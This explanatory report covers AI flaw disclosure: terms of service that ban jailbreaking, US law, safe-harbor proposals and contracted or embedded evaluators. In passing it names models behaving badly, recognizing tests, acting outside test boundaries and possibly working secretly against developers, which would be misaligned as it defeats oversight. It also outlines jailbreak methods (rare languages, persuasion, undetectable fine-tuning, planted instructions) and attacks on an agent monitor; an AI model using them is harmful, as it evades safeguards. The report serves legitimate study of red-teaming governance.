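# Norms for reporting AI flaws, and the attempts to open company terms of service to outside researchers

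## Outside testing, company terms and disclosure norms

AI flaw disclosure is the practice of finding faults in an artificial intelligence system and reporting them to the company that built it, to others they affect, or to the public. Some of this work is done by outside researchers, including academics, journalists and artists, who test a company's system without being employed, hired or invited by the company. They often use red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to learn how it fails. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw does not need to have hurt anybody to count.

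Software security has had a custom for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure, for about three decades. The person who finds a flaw tells the affected company first and publishes after an agreed or announced period. AI has no settled equivalent. AI companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that outsiders use to find flaws, and researchers disagree about what to do with the flaws they find.

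The contracts matter so much because whoever controls a researcher's account has a good deal of control over the research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the best-known AI models require an account and that only the user sees the output. By contrast, anyone can query a search engine without an account or read most posts on many social networks. Researchers can also run models that developers release for download on their own machines, with no account to lose, which helps explain why so much early testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models.

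### From the account to the forbidden output

A researcher who opens an account to test whether she can talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice accepts the company's terms of service, which are a contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover payment, ownership of the output, account closure and disputes, and anyone who uses ChatGPT agrees to them by using it. A separate usage policy lists the uses and outputs the company forbids. The contract requires users to follow that policy, so breaching the policy also breaches the contract.

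An outside researcher who gets a model to produce something it should refuse has probably broken the company's rules. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since November 20 forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI does not define the first phrase, so a careful tester has to guess what it covers. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026, bans intentionally bypassing the product's guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", for example by jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model drops its restrictions). It also adds a ban on sustained cruelty toward the company's models. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cruelty rule does not apply to "model testing and research", but the jailbreaking rule has no such exemption.

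A business account does not help, since OpenAI also bars business customers from bypassing safety measures. Moving to a competitor does not help either. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five companies prohibited abuse of the platform, often including breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that these terms would prohibit independent research on how easily guardrails give way.

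The restrictions exist to deter people such as would-be bombers, but they also let a company act quickly against a professor, whose request for bomb-making instructions would look much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic can both act without going to court. OpenAI can suspend or delete an account once it determines that the user broke the terms, and the user can then appeal to its support team. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, to slow or limit their access, or to end it.

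In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so others cannot judge how common such suspensions were. They do describe the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or refund, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

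A suspension can also cut users off from services other than the AI product. In December 2026 TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* described developers who had lost their email and stored files along with access to Google's AI tools. These were ordinary users rather than safety testers, and Google admitted that some of the bans were mistakes. It has since changed the terms of one tool, Antigravity, so that users who violate them lose access only to that tool.

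The slower remedy is a contract claim. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, but OpenAI may still go straight to a judge for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". In 2023, Midjourney more bluntly told users who knowingly infringed someone's copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

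### Two American laws

Beyond the contract there is the law, and in the United States researchers worry mainly about two statutes.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is often described as an anti-hacking law, but *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) notes that it covers more than hacking. The most relevant clause in the U.S. Code makes it an offense to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Simple trespass carries up to a year in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service, and victims can sue.

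In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Department of Justice (2020) argued for a broad reading of "exceeds authorized access", one that could cover a user with a valid account who breaks the terms. The defendant had searched a law-enforcement database in return for cash, which was not a purpose for which he was allowed to use it. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in 2021. Since then, a forbidden purpose has been a weak basis for a claim against someone who was entitled to the information. Testers face more legal risk if they extract data their account never gave them access to, such as other users' conversations.

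Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue anyone who circumvents a technical measure that controls access to a protected work, and willful circumvention for commercial gain can be a crime. The section fits AI testing only loosely, because a company would have to argue that its safeguard controls access to a copyrighted work, when the safeguard mainly controls what the model writes. Security researchers still found the section enough of a hindrance to ask for an exemption, and the US Copyright Office now allows some research on protected systems.

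It is hard to tell how much either law threatens AI testers in practice. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues considered the risk real. They cited the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, which OpenAI sought to have dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Companies can remove part of the risk to researchers by offering safe harbors. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue or report researchers who follow stated rules, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. HackerOne, a firm that helps companies handle reports from outside hackers, released a template for a legal safe harbor in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that adopts the template treats good-faith AI research as authorized, grants limited exemptions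 from restrictive terms and supports the researcher if a third party sues over authorized work.

Good-faith research means testing that aims to improve safety or security and tries to avoid harm. No company can promise good-faith researchers immunity from prosecution. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but its definition concerns security flaws and may not cover a tester who gets a model to produce hateful or dangerous text. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate whatever the tester's motive.

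### Reporting and publishing

Our researcher now has a result, and its type determines where she should send it. The table follows the definitions in *FLARE-AI*. Davidson and colleagues discuss the cases behind the last two examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behavior that lets someone violate a safety, security or similar policy | An image generator produces near-copies of artists' protected work |
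| Vulnerability | A weakness that could lead to an incident, in the language of security professionals | Instructions planted in a document can take control of a model that reads it |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to an incident, in the language of safety engineers | Chatbots vary widely in how suitably they answer people in a mental-health crisis |
| Incident | A real event that caused harm, loss or a policy violation | Users of xAI's Grok made sexualized images of real women and children, at least 20,000 of them within weeks |

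*FLARE-AI* defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" in identical words; the difference is which profession uses each term. The distinction still has practical effects because companies built their reporting channels for security. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other "AI model safety vulnerabilities" from its policy on cataloging security vulnerabilities and refers finders to other channels. It also runs a safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. The bounty excludes general jailbreaks too, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, to which researchers can apply. Anthropic provides an email address for reporting harmful outputs, which is useful but does not give researchers permission to test for them.

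The flaw she finds may also be transferable, meaning that it affects several developers' systems at once. She then has to write to each developer, because companies do not pass reports on by default. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that many researchers did not know which channels existed.

The last step is publication. People who find software flaws normally set a disclosure deadline, usually 90 days, after which they will publish whether or not the company has fixed the problem. OpenAI, however, asks people who report security incidents to share the information "unconditionally", and a deadline could be seen as a condition. When Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared experiences with other AI researchers in 2024, they found no common practice. Researchers differed on whether to notify the company at all before publishing, and on whether to release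 the prompts that had worked. Some people post jailbreaks directly on social media, while others tell a few friends or drop the subject. Dropping the subject is an example of a chilling effect, in which people avoid doing research or sharing findings for fear of reprisal.

### One rule as policy, norm and law

"Tell the developer before you publish" can be a company policy, a norm or a law, and its force differs in each case.

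OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that its staff and AI systems discover in other people's software. OpenAI said its systems had already found previously unknown vulnerabilities and that it expected to find more. The policy lists reasons for making a normally private report public, such as the vendor being unlikely to act, and reserves OpenAI's right to deviate from the whole procedure. OpenAI can also rewrite the policy alone, so software makers have no guarantee of advance notice.

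A norm is a shared expectation that people follow partly because others follow it and expect them to. Software security has such a norm for reporting flaws, and it is easiest to see when someone breaks it. In May 2026 a researcher known as Chaotic Eclipse published a way around BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. Microsoft complained that the publication violated "coordinated vulnerability best practices". The researcher answered that Microsoft had ignored attempts to communicate and had paid nothing for earlier reports. Both sides appealed to the same norm, since researchers who wait to publish expect the company to listen to them. Windows Central's *I have proof for every single word* reports that Microsoft also banned the researcher's account on GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, for reasons it did not specify.

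A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it. The European Union's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up processes for coordinated disclosure, and its Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must also have disclosure policies. All of these duties fall on the organization that receives the report, and none requires the finder to notify it before publishing. A legislature could encourage finders to give notice by protecting only those who do, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends safe harbors that depend on responsible disclosure.

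### Four views and what divides them

People who want a norm of outside testing and disclosure for AI disagree about where it should come from. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, with more than 350 signers of an open letter in March 2024, want companies to write permission for good-faith testing into their own terms. Others would leave testing to people the companies choose, from approved applicants to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access inside the company comparable to that of staff. A third camp holds that researchers should test, report and publish responsibly until companies and colleagues come to expect it. A fourth wants legislators to protect outside testing, or require companies to allow it, because companies can withdraw promises they make voluntarily.

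Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do restrictive terms deter research, misuse, or neither? If they deter little research, permission matters less than its advocates think. Do companies change their terms when people ask? If they don't, the case for legislation is much stronger. Who, if anyone, can fix an AI flaw after it is reported? Delaying publication for ninety days makes sense only if someone can use that time to fix the flaw. What makes a disclosure norm last after its founders move on, or after a company finds it inconvenient?

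## The case for writing permission into company terms

People who want companies to write permission into their terms rely mainly on the March 2024 paper by Longpre and 22 co-authors, whose fields include AI testing, security, privacy and law. Longpre and colleagues argue that outsiders find flaws a company's own staff miss, but that company terms forbid them to look. They add that the researchers companies choose to invite are too few to make up for the outsiders shut out. They conclude that each company should promise people who test in good faith a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against losing their accounts.

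An open letter put the same case to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney and others. Over 100 people had signed it when DailyAI published *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), including the journalist Julia Angwin and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. The count later passed 350. The signers accepted that terms of service "deter malicious use" but objected that the terms "offer no exemption for independent good faith research". They asked for a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" such research if it followed established disclosure rules. They also wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies would not choose their own evaluators.

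"Indemnify" was too strong a word, because it usually means covering someone's losses, and nothing in the proposal requires a company to pay for anything. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) changed "indemnifying" to "protecting" in the abstract of *Position*, the version they published at a machine-learning conference that July.

### Why in-house testing and invitations fall short

Longpre and colleagues list dozens of results that outsiders obtained on released models. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages that are rare in training data, and others by using persuasion techniques. Several teams removed a model's safety training through fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a company's model further on their own examples. Some of them did it in ways the company could not detect.

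Companies generally test models before release, so outsiders clearly added something. How much the staff had missed is less clear, because a company may know about a flaw and release the model anyway. Outsiders could not check this, because in early 2024 no company had published reproducible tests of its safeguards.

The authors expect gaps in companies' own testing for two reasons. A safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent everyone who uses the product around the world. The company also has an interest in the result, and hiring outside evaluators doesn't remove that interest, because the company picks them. They quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which joined a dozen other groups after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in saying that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework".

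According to Longpre and colleagues, restrictive terms may lead researchers to pick milder attacks than the ones they think important, or to test text when images would be more revealing. Many wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy them. Some show their results only to close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre also worried that an unwelcome finding could keep a researcher from later getting a job at the company. All of this comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They admit that the sample is skewed, because it leaves out everyone who decided against doing such research. The conversations are good evidence of what testers worry about, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much research the terms prevent.

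Companies could answer that serious researchers can apply for access. OpenAI had a researcher access program in early 2024, and Anthropic had a limited one. The authors complain that applicants without connections might never hear back, and they report a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. They acknowledge that a backlog of applications may have been part of the problem. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) ask why there are so many academic papers on AI flaws if the terms are so restrictive. They answer that much of the work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess, while thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. They don't give the size of either group, which they would need to support this answer.

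Longpre and colleagues argue that companies have reason to write this permission into their terms voluntarily, because they had already said they wanted outside scrutiny. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". OpenAI wrote in its publication policy that it was important for "the broader world" to be able to evaluate its products. Longpre and colleagues emailed the address OpenAI gave for papers to ask how research exemptions worked under its usage policy, but got no reply.

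### Seven companies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies to show how little protection existed. The table below gives the parts that most directly affect a tester's risk, as they stood in early 2024. Some have since changed.

| Company and system | Paid for reports of security flaws | Protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Heard appeals |
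|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | None | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Security and privacy research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
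| Midjourney, version 6 | No | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No | No legal promise, but stress testing allowed if testers reported harmful outputs | No | No | No |

OpenAI does best, partly because it widened its safe harbor in January 2024 after reading a draft of the paper. Even then, the authors could not tell exactly which safety research the safe harbor covered. Inflection was the only company to offer users both some kind of reason and an appeal, but it offered researchers no protection. The entry for Google is doubtful because the authors list Google elsewhere in the paper among the companies with safe harbors.

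The protection column matters most for the argument. The companies that had made legal promises had made them mainly to security researchers, who look for problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Those promises mostly did not cover a researcher who got a chatbot to write hate speech, although the usage policy forbade hate speech by name.

### The two promises and what researchers owe in return

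Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company promises not to take or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the rules for testing and reporting. Threats matter because few researchers can afford to test them in court. Abdo and colleagues made that point about social media in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University.

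The company also makes four more specific commitments. It will not bring a claim against the researcher under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around its technical protections. It will treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. It waives any part of its terms or usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for that research, so a researcher who also used her account to send spam could still face a claim over the spam. Finally, if somebody else sues her, the company will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith, though it does not promise to pay for her lawyer.

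Under the technical safe harbor, the company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, a softer commitment than the flat legal promise not to sue. It also promises not to limit research because the results may hurt its interests, and to run an access program in which independent reviewers judge proposals openly and promptly. If the company restricts an account for suspected misuse, the researcher can appeal through a transparent process, and the company will restore the account if the research turns out to have been in good faith.

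In return, the researcher accepts duties drawn largely from security research. She may study any AI behavior, including behavior the usage policy forbids, but only on systems the company has put in scope. She must not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or spoil the product for other users. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop testing, report it at once and delete her copies.

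The researcher must also report what she finds promptly and keep the details confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days. After that she may publish them, even if the company objects, unless doing so would break the law.

Existing company policies can resemble the 2024 proposal but still let the company decide when researchers may publish. OpenAI's security bounty rules require testers to keep details confidential until its security team authorizes release, which the team only "aims" to do within 90 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks researchers to wait for written notice from the company and sets no time limit. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would not have to rely on that goodwill because they would know the publication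 date from the start.

### Who decides what good faith means

Both promises cover only good-faith research, so it matters a lot who decides what qualifies. Longpre and colleagues borrowed the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research and extended it beyond security to cover attempts to elicit any unwanted behavior that a usage policy normally forbids.

Their most important condition for the legal safe harbor is that the company must not judge good faith "at the sole discretion" of its own staff. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that right in early 2024. Anthropic still reserved it in the bug bounty policy it published on May 7, 2026, though it also said it would generally presume good faith in anyone who followed the rules. That presumption is probably enough for a researcher who reports an ordinary bug. A researcher whose finding will embarrass the company most needs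 a promise she can rely on, and the presumption gives her much less assurance because Anthropic can drop it.

Under the proposal, a researcher's legal protection would depend on what she did, judged afterward. If a company sued, she would have to show in court that she stayed within scope, reported promptly, protected other people's data and kept quiet for the agreed period. The protection would cover professors and amateurs alike, but only if they followed these rules.

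This principle comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers had drafted a law to protect research on social media. Their draft covered projects rather than a list of approved people. They reasoned that people without formal credentials do a lot of useful work, and that "researcher" and especially "journalist" are hard to define. Letting platforms or the government decide who qualifies would undermine the protection, and a narrow legal definition might also violate the First Amendment.

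The principle is somewhat weaker in a company's terms than in a statute. Under the Knight draft, a judge would apply a test written by Congress, whereas under a voluntary safe harbor the judge would be interpreting the company's own promise. If that promise reserves sole discretion to the company, the judge may well defer to the company, which is a good reason for the authors to care so much about that phrase.

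### HackerOne's version

In January 2026 HackerOne turned much of the legal half of this proposal into standard wording that its customers can adopt. HackerOne lists the 2024 policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre in its guidance as one of the recommendations the wording aligns with. A company can adopt the wording by selecting one option in a settings menu, but can switch it off only through its HackerOne account manager.

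HackerOne already had a statement for security research, the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which covers people who access a computer "solely" to test for or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". Its new *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" and drops the word "solely". A chatbot that gives dangerous advice has produced an unintended outcome even if nobody has broken into anything, so the new definition covers tests that the older one leaves in doubt.

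A company that adopts the AI statement exempts good-faith research from its restrictive terms and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she got around technical protections. If someone else sues her, the company promises only to make her good faith known if she asks. These commitments are very similar to the legal safe harbor of 2024, though the promise not to report her goes slightly further.

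The statement has no equivalent of the technical safe harbor. The company does not promise to leave accounts open, hear appeals or restore access. A suspended researcher could reasonably argue that the exemption from the terms removes the usual ground for suspending her, but she would have no procedure for making that argument.

HackerOne (2026) also limits the promise to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which excludes third-party systems. This limit makes legal sense, since a company can't waive another company's rights, but it leaves a gap in practice because many businesses build their products on models that belong to someone else.

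Researchers also face a gap in criminal law, since no company can promise them immunity from prosecution. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance on AI. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues said their legal safe harbor would cover only civil liability and suggested that governments deal with the rest.

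HackerOne agrees with the authors about who should decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its guidance says that good faith "should not be unilaterally determined by an organization" and that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. This is better than leaving the decision to the company alone, but the rule is in the guidance and not in the statement that researchers see on a company's page, and HackerOne names nobody to settle a dispute. Best practices are also an unreliable guide because researchers in this field do not yet agree on whether to warn a company before publishing.

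The 2026 definition of good faith is also narrower because it requires researchers to use their results mainly to make the AI system, or the people who use it, safer or more secure. Many of the people AI systems harm do not use them. For example, an artist who shows that an image generator copies other artists' work is mainly helping people who may never have used it. Such research fits the 2024 proposal more easily than the 2026 wording.

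### One test under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Zulu than in English. She writes 200 requests for bomb-making instructions, translates them into Zulu and sends them from her own account. The chatbot refuses most but answers eleven. She wants to tell the company and then publish.

Under ordinary terms, she has been in breach since her first attempt to get past the safeguards, however the chatbot replied. The company may close her account at request 40, and she then loses it for all her other work too. If she finishes, reporting the flaw means sending the company a detailed account of how she broke its rules. The company may well thank her, but she can't know that until she has sent the report.

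If the company had a security-only safe harbor like the one in Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, which puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope, she could email the company her eleven answers, but the promise not to sue would not clearly cover the way she got them. If one of the Zulu requests had made the chatbot reveal another customer's conversation, she would have found a security flaw. The safe harbor could then have covered her, provided she went no further than she needed to prove the flaw, kept none of the data and reported it. Her protection would depend on the model's output, which she could not have known when she sent the request.

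If the company has adopted HackerOne's 2026 statement, she is much better protected. The eleven answers are unintended outcomes, so the company treats her testing as authorized, sets aside the rule against bypassing safeguards and agrees not to sue or report her. She should first check that the chatbot is on the company's list of systems in scope, because adopting the statement does not change that list. The promises also apply to research "reported to us while this program is active", so she is safer if she reports promptly. Her position would be less clear if she had found nothing and written to nobody.

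She could still lose her account at request 40. An automated filter detects repeated requests for bomb instructions, and the statement doesn't require the company to look into why she sent them. She could also face trouble if she sent the same requests to a bank's customer-service assistant that ran on another firm's model. The bank's promise would bind only the bank, so the model's developer could still enforce its own terms against her.

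### Would the promise shield misuse?

A malicious user can always claim to be a researcher. When Facebook turned down a similar request from the Knight Institute in 2018, it said it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the tools involved.

The authors' reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a company decides whether to sue after the event, when it can look at what the person did. Someone who gets bomb instructions out of a chatbot in order to build a bomb has not reported the flaw promptly or taken care to avoid harm, and so has no claim to protection. The company keeps its filters and its right to sue anyone who breaks the rules of the safe harbor. In a summary that the Knight First Amendment Institute published with the open letter, the authors add that the present arrangement favors malicious users, since it discourages honest researchers from investigating the weaknesses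 those users exploit.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre go further in their 2024 memo, writing that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway and secrecy would only keep the public from knowing about them. This is more than the evidence supports. Some flaws would stay unknown for longer if fewer people looked, and if a researcher publishes a working prompt after 90 days and the company has not managed to block it, anyone can use it. The 2024 paper is more careful. It predicts that the benefits will outweigh the risks but says that the trade-off deserves more empirical study.

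The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor. A company suspends accounts to stop harm while it is happening, before anyone can review what the user did. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and offer two ways around it. One is to let outside organizations decide which researchers get access. These could be universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing and data with researchers. Each organization would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues recognize that companies might accept only a few partners and leave out their critics.

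The other way combines advance registration with appeals. A researcher would file her name, affiliation, access key, topics and timetable before she started. If a filter flagged her account, the company would look for her form and could suspend her if it found none. If she had filed one, the company would check whether she belonged to a recognized research institution, whether the flagged requests matched her plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. It could still suspend her if it had doubts, but it would have to give her institution a reason, and she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

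Companies already have ways to identify security researchers' traffic. Anthropic, for example, requires people in its bounty program to open accounts with a HackerOne email address and to mark their requests with their HackerOne name. A similar system looks workable for people who test the outputs of a company's models.

The drawback is that protection again depends on who the researcher is. The legal safe harbor was meant to protect anyone who behaved well, but the account check starts with where the researcher works. By February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) was describing the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers". People like Reid Southen, the paper's own example, could lose out. Midjourney kept suspending the artist's account after he exposed its copying, and he is the only one of the 2024 proposal's 23 authors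 listed without an institution.

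## The case for testing by people the companies choose

Supporters of controlled access think a researcher's protection should depend on who she is. If a company knows who is testing its system and under what contract, it doesn't have to guess at her motives and can weaken the system's safeguards for her. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some tests of hacking ability use weakened safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. No company could safely give a model with weakened safeguards to everyone who claimed to be a researcher.

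Some findings are also dangerous to publish. In the summer of 2026, two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Publishing the full report would presumably have helped anyone trying to evade the monitor before OpenAI repaired it.

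Companies also have limited staff time. Someone has to reproduce each reported flaw, check whether it is new and decide how serious it is, and jailbreaks are easy to produce. But companies can sort reports by importance, so a shortage of staff does little to justify forbidding the tests.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they point out that chosen testers can see more than outsiders. Even with a perfect safe harbor, outsiders learn only how a released product answers. They can't test a model that the company uses only internally, read its training records or ask an engineer how a safeguard works. This access matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, warned that evaluators are losing the ability to observe models that believe nobody is watching. Someone inside the company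 can read transcripts of a model's ordinary work, which contains fewer signs that it is being tested.

### Bounties, applications and invitations

Bug bounties are the loosest form of controlled testing. Almost anyone can submit a report, and participants have only the access that any customer has. The company keeps control by choosing which flaws it pays for, so OpenAI and Anthropic can exclude general jailbreaks.

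Anthropic's disclosure policy also limits how people test. CyberScoop quotes it as covering people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and who do only what is "minimally required" to prove it exists. Those limits suit a tester who only needs to show that a flaw exists much better than one who wants to measure how often a safeguard fails, which takes hundreds of attempts.

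The same policy makes finders wait for Anthropic's notice before they publish. A fair reason for this is that Anthropic usually knows better than the finder how long a repair will take and who is exposed in the meantime. But a finder who never receives notice can't publish without breaking the policy.

In researcher access programs, companies choose who takes part rather than which flaws to look for. OpenAI takes applications for one that focuses on subjects such as safety and misuse. These programs usually give researchers free or discounted use of publicly available models, and the researchers study and write up their own questions.

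OpenAI has more control over its red-team network. It vets the applicants, commissions each project and decides which members to call on, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI therefore chooses both the testers and the question, which is efficient if it already knows what kinds of flaws to look for.

### Evaluators under contract

Contracted evaluators are usually organizations, and companies give them more access. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, is one of the most prominent. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of the post, so readers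 could at least allow for them.

METR had somewhat more control when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

Contracted evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models on biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model before release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to change that.

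Companies still get credit for outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing".

The companies have some reason to be careful about what they share. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which even cover the organization's funding and its relationships with AI companies. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an access key for publicly available models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

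Tests can be unsafe even when the company has vetted the testers. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents at two of its testing partners in which models acted outside the intended boundaries of a test.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators get the most access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12, 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

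OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. The two researchers who attacked its monitoring system that summer came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary.

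The right to publish was the hardest issue to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

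Ten days later Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without its approval. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes those terms and a three-tier system in which evaluators gain access and publication rights as they move up. On November 16, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

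| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Employee-like access planned, but still more limited than METR's in October | Fewer rights than METR; Anthropic reserves approval over reports from firms new to it |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
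| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, records and employees | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavorable |
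| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI says its assessors can publish their findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, documents and researchers | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
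| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

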